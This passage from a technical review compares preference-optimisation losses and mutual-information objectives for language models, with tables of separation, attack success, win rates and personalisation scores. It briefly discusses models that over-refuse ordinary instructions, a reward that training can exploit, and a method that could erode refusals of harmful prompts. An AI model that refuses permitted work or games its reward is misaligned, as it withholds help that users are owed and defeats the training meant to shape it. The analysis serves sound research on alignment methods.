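If each token of a preferred completion becomes 5% more probable, the critic at β = 0.15 is only 0.007, so NCA's weights on the two completions remain nearly equal, as they were at the start. DPO's weights are also equal, so the two losses push the model in the same direction. The Adam optimiser largely removes the difference in scale, so one would expect DPO and NCA to score similarly. At β = 10, the same change raises the critic to 0.49, and MIO's upward weight on the preferred completion falls to less than a third of its starting value. The loss's limit on preferred completions therefore matters at MIO's settings but has almost no effect at NCA's.

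If the baselines instead used summed log-probabilities, their β is on a different scale. For a 200-token completion, β = 10 with averaging is equivalent to β = 0.05 with summing, which is within NCA's range. The main remaining difference would then be length normalisation, which changes the relative weights of long and short completions.

Training NCA with MIO's settings, or MIO with NCA's, would show which explanation is right. Training DPO with averaged log-probabilities and β between 5 and 10 would also be useful, since Lv and colleagues did not search that range for DPO.

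### KLDO against BCO

Haldar and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) made the closest comparison of the DV and JS surrogates. They trained KLDO and BCO, which share a critic and a contrast distribution, on the same data with the same settings. The figures here come from the first version of the paper.

The comparison covers five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained with KLDO, BCO, KTO and DPO. The training dataset pairs compliance with refusal, and half its prompts are harmful. Training used β = 0.1 and LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the full model. Using one setting for every loss avoids unequal tuning, but that setting may suit one loss better than another.

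They used three outcome measures:

- Separation is the Bhattacharyya distance between the model's internal representations of harmless and harmful prompts. It treats each group as a Gaussian cluster and grows as the clusters overlap less.
- The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial test prompts that draw an undesired response. Lower is better.
- The win rate is the percentage of answers to ordinary instructions that GPT-4o, acting as judge, prefers to those of the KLDO-trained model.

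| Model | Separation, BCO | Separation, KLDO | Attack success, BCO | Attack success, KLDO | Win rate of BCO over KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 6.50 | 5.75 | 4.66% | 10.77% | 45.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 3.43 | 4.42 | 0.00% | 8.08% | 32.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.91 | 10.13 | 1.73% | 2.88% | 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.94 | 5.98 | 3.08% | 1.92% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.77 | 9.19 | 0.58% | 0.19% | 53.6% |

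Neither surrogate is consistently better. BCO separates the prompts more on three models and KLDO on two. BCO also has the lower attack success rate on three models, including the only two with large gaps. On the three models without large gaps, the two surrogates differ by two to six of the 520 test prompts. KLDO has the better win rate on three models, by a wide margin on Gemma2-2B.

Haldar and colleagues conclude that KLDO offers the best balance between robustness and usefulness. Their strongest evidence is from Gemma2-2B, where the judge preferred KLDO's answers to BCO's 87% of the time and KLDO failed on only six more adversarial prompts. But on all five models, the loss with the lower attack success rate also has the lower win rate. This would happen if the two losses differed mainly in how readily they made models refuse, because a model that refuses too often resists adversarial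 prompts but loses comparisons on ordinary instructions. Counting refusals on harmless prompts would test this explanation.

DPO on Mistral-7B had both the highest win rate against KLDO (59.8%) and the highest attack success rate (87.7%) of any combination of model and loss in the study.

The reported errors on the win rates are about 1.4 points, so using a different sample of instructions would not explain most of the differences between KLDO and BCO. These errors don't include variation between training runs, and the study reports one result for each model and loss.

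### Whether separation measures the surrogate

Haldar and colleagues expected KL to separate preferred from dispreferred completions better because it has no upper limit. The average separation over the five models is 2.8 for DPO, 3.8 for KTO, 6.7 for BCO and 7.1 for KLDO. This matches the order in which the corresponding quantities saturated in their Gaussian calculation, which supports their argument. The gap between DPO and BCO is large on four of the models. However, KLDO averages higher than BCO only because of Gemma2-2B. Without that model, BCO averages 7.7 and KLDO 6.3.

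The measure is also only indirectly related to the divergence. The losses estimate how different the completions are, whereas the experiment measures how far apart the model places harmless and harmful prompts. Haldar and colleagues connect the two with a theorem that a policy contains enough information to classify a prompt as harmless or harmful if it multiplies the reference by a non-decreasing function of the density ratio D+/D-. But KLDO and BCO have the same optimal policy, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one to separate prompts better than the other.

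Separation is also an uncertain guide to robustness. Across models and losses, Haldar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between separation and the logarithm of the attack success rate (p = 0.027), but the results come from only five underlying models and so are not independent. When KLDO and BCO were compared directly, the loss with the greater separation had the higher attack success rate on four of the five models.

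The type of data mattered more than the choice between KL and JS. Haldar and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-1B on their ordinary preference data:

| Llama3.2-1B | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, preference data | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Separation, compliance-refusal data | 2.91 | 3.71 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| Attack success, preference data | 8.84% | 32.12% | 9.80% | 22.12% |
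| Attack success, compliance-refusal data | 6.15% | 13.27% | 4.66% | 10.77% |

On preference data, all four losses give similar separations, and KLDO ties with DPO for the lowest. On compliance-refusal data, the separations for KLDO and BCO are more than twice what they are on preference data. The advantage over DPO therefore appears only when preferred and dispreferred completions are easy to tell apart, as expected from the saturation argument. However, BCO benefits as much as KLDO, so the result is not evidence that an unbounded divergence is better than a bounded one.

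Imitation of GPT-4's answers may explain KLDO's win rates more simply than sensitivity to separation does. Most of the five models were base models that continued text rather than answering questions, so they also had to learn to follow instructions from this data. A model can quickly learn to tell GPT-4's answers to harmless prompts from the fixed refusal. BCO and DPO then put little weight on the GPT-4 answers, whereas KLDO keeps imitating them at full weight through all five epochs. If so, the surrogate affects the result through its similarity to supervised fine-tuning. The comparison lacks a baseline fine-tuned on the preferred answers alone, which would show how much imitation contributes. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because BCO had the better win rate on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

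### Why the two studies favour different surrogates

The studies compare different losses, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Haldar and colleagues compare KL with JS, while Lv and colleagues compare JS with InfoNCE, the bound behind DPO, and do not include KLDO as a baseline. MIO could outperform DPO at mathematics while KLDO outperformed BCO in safety training, and neither result would show whether DV or JS is better.

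The ranking of losses that appear in both studies can change with the outcome measure. On Mistral-7B, Lv and colleagues found that KTO scored higher than DPO on five tests, lower on two and equal on one. In the study by Haldar and colleagues, DPO's answers beat KLDO's 59.8% of the time and KTO's beat KLDO's 46.1% of the time, but DPO was much less robust. The training data, starting models and settings also differed, so the reversal has several possible causes.

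Part of MIO's advantage might come from using the mixture M, instead of D-, as its contrast distribution. Lv and colleagues compare MIO with DIL, a family of losses whose logistic version, DIL-BCE, contrasts D+ with D-. MIO beats DIL on every test with all three models. However, Lv and colleagues do not say which version of DIL they used, and they searched β for it between 0.8 and 1.2, well below MIO's range, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture.

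Differences in tuning and length normalisation are the explanation with the most direct evidence, because the NCA scores suggest that they can account for MIO's whole average lead over DPO. They can't explain the differences between KLDO and BCO, which used identical settings, although identical settings can still favour one loss. For example, KLDO has no minimum on finite data, so its results may depend more on when training stops.

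A better experiment would combine each surrogate with each contrast distribution, giving four losses (DV against D-, DV against M, JS against D- and JS against M). All four would use the same data and length normalisation, with β tuned separately for each on held-out data. Each loss would need several training runs, evaluated on both reasoning and safety tests. If JS consistently outperformed DV with both contrast distributions, that would suggest the surrogate itself affects performance, whereas if M outperformed D- with both surrogates, that would suggest the contrast distribution does.

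Neither study includes InfoPO, a KL-based loss that would be a useful addition. Like MIO, it resists a joint fall in the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses. If InfoPO matched MIO under equal tuning, this shared property would explain their performance better than the choice between KL and JS.

The general family behind f-GRPO and the ranked loss would make it easy to test more divergences, but the divergences' links scale the critic differently, so a fair comparison would need a separate β for each. All the bounded divergences are already at their maximum in f-GRPO, so if one outperformed another there, the cause would be how it weights completions during training.

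## Training a policy to raise the mutual information between prompt and response

Ordinary preference losses can't change the mutual information they bound, because the dataset fixes it. The situation is different when the two variables are a prompt X, drawn from a set of prompts, and a response Y that the policy itself writes. Every update to the policy then changes their joint distribution and the information between them:

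I_π(X; Y) = E log [π(y | x) / π(y)],

where π(y) is the average of π(y | x′) over all prompts x′. The logarithm inside the average is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of one prompt and one response. It is positive when the response is more likely after this prompt than after a typical one, and close to zero for a generic response such as "It depends". *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same average to measure how strongly a language model associates responses with prompts.

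Suppose there are two equally common prompts and two possible responses, one matched to each prompt. A base model gives the matching response with probability 0.8, so each response has probability 0.5 overall. The PMI is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the matching response and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the other. The average, 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, gives a mutual information of 0.193 nats. It would reach its maximum, ln 2, if the model always gave the matching response.

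### MIPO: preference pairs without labels

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses this idea to build preference data without labelling. Its method, mutual information preference optimisation (MIPO), samples a response to a prompt x from the base model and uses it as the preferred completion. The dispreferred completion is a response that the same model gave to a random other prompt. MIPO then runs ordinary DPO on the pairs, with x as the prompt and the base model as the reference.

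The best critic follows from the odds that DPO has to fit. Let p be the base model, and suppose the two responses y and y′ arrive in random order. The odds that y answers x and y′ answers a random prompt, rather than the reverse, are

[p(y | x) · p(y′)] / [p(y′ | x) · p(y)] = exp(PMI(x, y) − PMI(x, y′)).

DPO models these odds as exp(T(x, y) − T(x, y′)). The best critic is therefore

T(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)],

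plus any constant for the prompt, which DPO ignores. The corresponding policy is proportional to p(y | x) · [p(y | x)/p(y)]^(1/β).

In the example with β = 1, a prompt's own response gets weight 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and the other response gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These weights normalise to probabilities of 0.941 and 0.059, and the mutual information rises from 0.193 to 0.469 nats. With β = 0.1, the odds of the prompt's own response would rise from 4 to about 4 million.

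These figures assume that the random prompt is sometimes x itself, so that dispreferred responses follow p(y). MIPO excludes x. With only two prompts, it would always use the other one, and the probability would rise to 0.985. The exclusion makes almost no difference when there are thousands of prompts.

The DPO loss still bounds a fixed quantity, which is the information under the base model. In the example, the bound reaches at most 0.096 of the 0.193 nats. Nam and colleagues accordingly claim only that MIPO maximises pointwise mutual information "under the base LLM". But the policy's own information also rises, and for the ideal policy this is guaranteed. That policy maximises

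E over π of [PMI(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where PMI is still calculated from the base model. The average PMI under the policy can't exceed I_π(X; Y), since the difference is a KL divergence between two distributions over prompts given the response. Before training, the two are equal and the penalty is zero, so the ideal policy must score at least the base model's information. Its own information is therefore at least the base model's plus β · KL(π ‖ p). In the example, this guarantees 0.193 + 0.081 = 0.274 nats, and the true value is 0.469.

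For personalisation, Nam and colleagues split the prompt into a query and a user's context, such as a preference for answers that consider dietary needs. Both responses in a pair answer the same query, but the dispreferred one uses another user's context or none. Training then aims to raise the mutual information between the response and the context, given the query.

Leaving out the context changes the target slightly. A model's context-free answer differs from the average of its answers to different users, so the critic also rewards anything that personalised answers share but generic ones lack. For example, it would reward an opening that acknowledges the user's wishes, even if every user got the same opening.

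### SAMI, the forerunner

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied InfoNCE to written principles and responses. In its method, SAMI, a language model writes principles and their opposites, and combinations of these form "constitutions". The model being trained answers each query under two different constitutions. Training makes each response more probable under its own constitution than under the other, and more probable than the other response under the same constitution. Both comparisons give lower bounds on the mutual information between response and constitution, given the query.

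In SAMI, the policy both writes the responses and scores them, so training changes the mutual information as well as the estimate of it. MIPO instead keeps the reward fixed by calculating it from the base model. SAMI runs for three rounds, each starting from the base model but using responses from the previous round's model. The dialogue experiment took only two, four and six gradient steps in the three rounds. Fränken and colleagues kept training short because longer runs could produce "gibberish".

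Fränken and colleagues compare responses by their raw log-probabilities, which they justify by assuming that the sampled responses are equally probable overall. The bound remains valid without this assumption but may be loose. A long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, even under its own constitution. The loss then raises the long response's probability and lowers the short one's, which may contribute to the length bias that Fränken and colleagues report.

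With GPT-4 as judge and a correction for length, SAMI-trained Mistral-7B beat its base model on 66% of helpfulness queries and 77% of harmlessness queries. It beat the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B about 55% of the time. In summarisation, Mixtral-8x7B trained on principles written by the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct beat that model 65% of the time. Llama3-70B, reasoning before it summarised, beat its base model 67% of the time on principles held out from training. The bound on mutual information also rose, as expected, since training maximises it.

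*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) tested SAMI on a wider range of tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 judged that SAMI followed the principles better than DPO in 57.5% of comparisons. After an initial attempt with self-generated data, the responses came from the stronger instruction-tuned version of the model. Because the policy no longer wrote the data, the mutual information between principles and responses was fixed, as in ordinary preference training.

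### What MIPO improved

Nam and colleagues trained five instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested personalisation on Community Alignment, PRISM and Multifaceted Bench, arithmetic on GSM8K and SVAMP, and multiple-choice science on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

The table gives averages over each group of tests. Personalisation scores are win rates, including ties, against the answers users had chosen, or against GPT-4o's answers for Multifaceted Bench. The "prompted" model sees the user's context but has no further training. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses.

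| Model | Personalisation: prompted | SFT | SAMI | MIPO | Maths and science: untrained | SFT | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 45.1 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 66.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.2 |

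The paper's headline figures are relative gains of 3–16% on personalisation for four models, 51% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and up to 20% on maths and science. In percentage points, personalisation scores rise by 2 to 24 and scores on the other tests by 0.5 to 7.5. The gains are smallest for the 7B model. MIPO and SAMI are about equal on personalisation, except on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The comparison with SFT is the best evidence that the contrast matters. One version of MIPO reshuffles the preferred responses among prompts to create the dispreferred ones, so it trains on the same text as SFT. On maths and science, SFT lowered the average score of all five models, while MIPO raised it.

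MIPO's scores are the best from several ways of choosing the dispreferred response, which favours it somewhat. This hardly matters for personalisation, since always leaving out the context would lower the four smaller models' averages by less than a point. For Llama-3.2-1B on maths and science, reshuffling averages 45.3 and newly sampled responses average 40.1. The 40.1 may be wrong, because the paper prints the same score and standard deviation for ARC-Challenge as for GSM8K.

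The personalisation scores also depend on the judge, a larger model from the same family. Nam and colleagues report that the judges' choices matched human choices at least 92% of the time, but this counts ties as correct. Without ties, agreement was 63–78%. A judge that gives every answer the same score would get 100% if ties count as correct, and Qwen2.5-3B got 100% on Community Alignment by giving nearly every answer the top score. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Nam and colleagues used stronger judges, four GPT and Gemini models, which chose MIPO's answers over the prompted model's in 54–62% of comparisons.

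Nam and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the policy's current PMI as the reward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this lowered average personalisation from 47.3 to 36.3. They argue that a reward calculated from the changing policy is easier to exploit. For example, training could raise the reward by making the response less probable without the context, even if the response gets no better.

The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score from 84.5 to 69.8 even when the reward was for correct answers, so poor tuning could explain both failures. SAMI did well even though it also scores responses with the changing policy. On Qwen2.5-7B, PPO with both a judge's score and the PMI reward averaged 76.3, the highest of any method, compared with 73.4 for the judge's score alone.

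### Distinctive but wrong responses

Mutual information doesn't depend on which response is correct. Suppose each prompt's usual response in the two-prompt example is the wrong one. The base model is then right 20% of the time, and MIPO with β = 1 reduces this to 6%. The mutual information still rises from 0.193 to 0.469 nats.

If two responses occur only after prompt x, their PMI with x is the same, −log p(x), however probable each one is, so the ideal MIPO policy leaves their relative odds as they were in the base model. A worked solution, for example, usually repeats the numbers in the problem, which identifies the problem whether or not the final answer is right. If every response identified its prompt, the reward would be constant for each prompt and the ideal policy would be the base model.

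MIPO's gains on maths and science must therefore come from elsewhere. It may suppress generic or off-topic responses, which would fit the large gain for the smallest model. In multiple-choice tests, it could also correct a bias towards one letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.4 on one question, but its averages over all questions are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for C. The ratios of probability to average are 1 for A and 2 for C, so at β = 1 the weights become 0.5 and 0.8, and the model switches to C. This improves accuracy only if answers that get more than their average probability tend to be correct.

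Refusals are a more serious problem because they are generic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the base model refuses each of these with the same sentence 90% of the time and otherwise gives a detailed answer unique to that prompt. The refusal is ten times as likely after a harmful prompt as it is overall, but each detailed answer is 1,000 times as likely after its own prompt. At β = 1, the ideal policy therefore refuses harmful prompts only about 8% of the time. The rate would fall less if refusals mentioned the specific request. None of the seven tests measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

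MIPO can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that it reduced the model's uncertainty over the answer options on questions the model answered correctly. In the two-prompt example, uncertainty about the response given the prompt falls from 0.500 to 0.224 nats whether the favoured response is right or wrong.

The finding that MIPO makes outputs more diverse needs a similar qualification. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between responses, fell from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but barely changed for the 7B model. Higher mutual information makes responses to different contexts differ more, but repeated responses to the same context can become more alike, as they do in the example.

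Distinctive responses are more useful when a separate process can pick out the correct one. *Structured Response Diversity with Mutual Information* adds a hidden "strategy" variable to the prompt and rewards responses that reveal which strategy the model used. On GSM8K, the token-level version of this reward raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right by a median of about 4%, without reducing single-attempt accuracy.

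### RMiPO: information as a margin

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same kind of PMI but uses it to weight ordinary preference pairs. Its method, RMiPO, computes each completion's log-probability under the current policy with and without the prompt, and takes the difference as the PMI estimate. As with MIPO's missing contexts, the probability without a prompt only approximates the average over prompts.

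The difference between the PMI of the preferred and dispreferred completions, Δpmi, sets a margin for each pair:

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, Δpmi)).

The loss is −log σ(ΔR − γ), where γ is the margin and ΔR is β times the difference between the two completions' log-probabilities per token. Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to σ(γ − ΔR), so a larger margin gives the pair more weight. Pairs whose preferred completion is clearly more specific to the prompt get a small margin, and the others get a large one. As long as training treats γ as a constant, the mutual information affects only how much weight each pair gets. The objective is still to fit the preference labels, which provide the check on quality that MIPO lacks.

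The formula uses the PMI of whole completions, so the margin for long completions is nearly always close to one of its two limits. For example, a difference of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens gives a Δpmi of 10, and exp(−10) is about 0.00005.

Liao and colleagues adapt γ rather than β because they believe β only rescales the gradient and doesn't change the optimum. But β also multiplies the log-probability gap inside the sigmoid, so with inconsistent labels and a fixed γ, halving β doubles the gap at the optimum.

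They trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B models on UltraFeedback and report better results than DPO, SimPO and other baselines, with 15–20% lower training costs. The saving probably comes from dropping the reference model, since they report that SimPO, which also has none, takes about 20% less time than DPO.

### MI-EPO: information about the user's priorities

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* makes information part of the objective. Its method, MI-EPO, trains one policy to follow a preference vector in the prompt, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The policy samples two responses, and a separate reward model for each goal picks the better one. The objective is

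I(Y; W | X) + Σ w_k · I(Y; C_k | X, W),

where W is the preference vector, w_k the weight on goal k and C_k the label for that goal. The method uses a DPO loss for each label term and InfoNCE with one wrong vector for the first term.

Training can't raise the label terms, even though the policy now generates the responses. Each term stays at ln 2 − ½ nats (which also rounds to 0.193, by coincidence) for any policy, as long as a consistent score ranks its samples without ties. The policy still learns from the DPO losses which responses score well, but only the information about the preference vector can increase.

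MI-EPO estimates the mutual information by comparing the log-ratio critic for the same response under the right vector and a random wrong one. The critic measures changes from the reference, so the bound is zero before training even if the reference already follows the vectors. A stop-gradient holds the right vector's score fixed during each update, so the InfoNCE loss only makes the response less likely under the wrong vector, and the DPO losses have to supply the direction of improvement.

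Removing the InfoNCE term turns MI-EPO into an earlier method, MO-ODPO, so comparing the two methods directly tests the term's effect. Hypervolume (higher is better) measures the range of good trade-offs a method achieves. The dispersion score (lower is better) measures how much rewards vary under the same vector.

| Task and model | Hypervolume, MO-ODPO | Hypervolume, MI-EPO | Dispersion, MO-ODPO | Dispersion, MI-EPO |
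|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two goals, Alpaca-7B | 1.54 | 2.70 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Assistant, two goals, Qwen3-8B | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Assistant, three goals, Qwen3-8B | 3.12 | 5.84 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

MI-EPO also matched rewards to the requested priorities better in all three settings. The paper gives the first hypervolume gain as 68.8%, but the figures in its table give 75%, so one of them is presumably a misprint. The results have no error bars and rely on reward models rather than human judgements. They are still more direct evidence for an information term than MIPO's comparison with PPO, because MI-EPO's baseline differs from it only in lacking that term.
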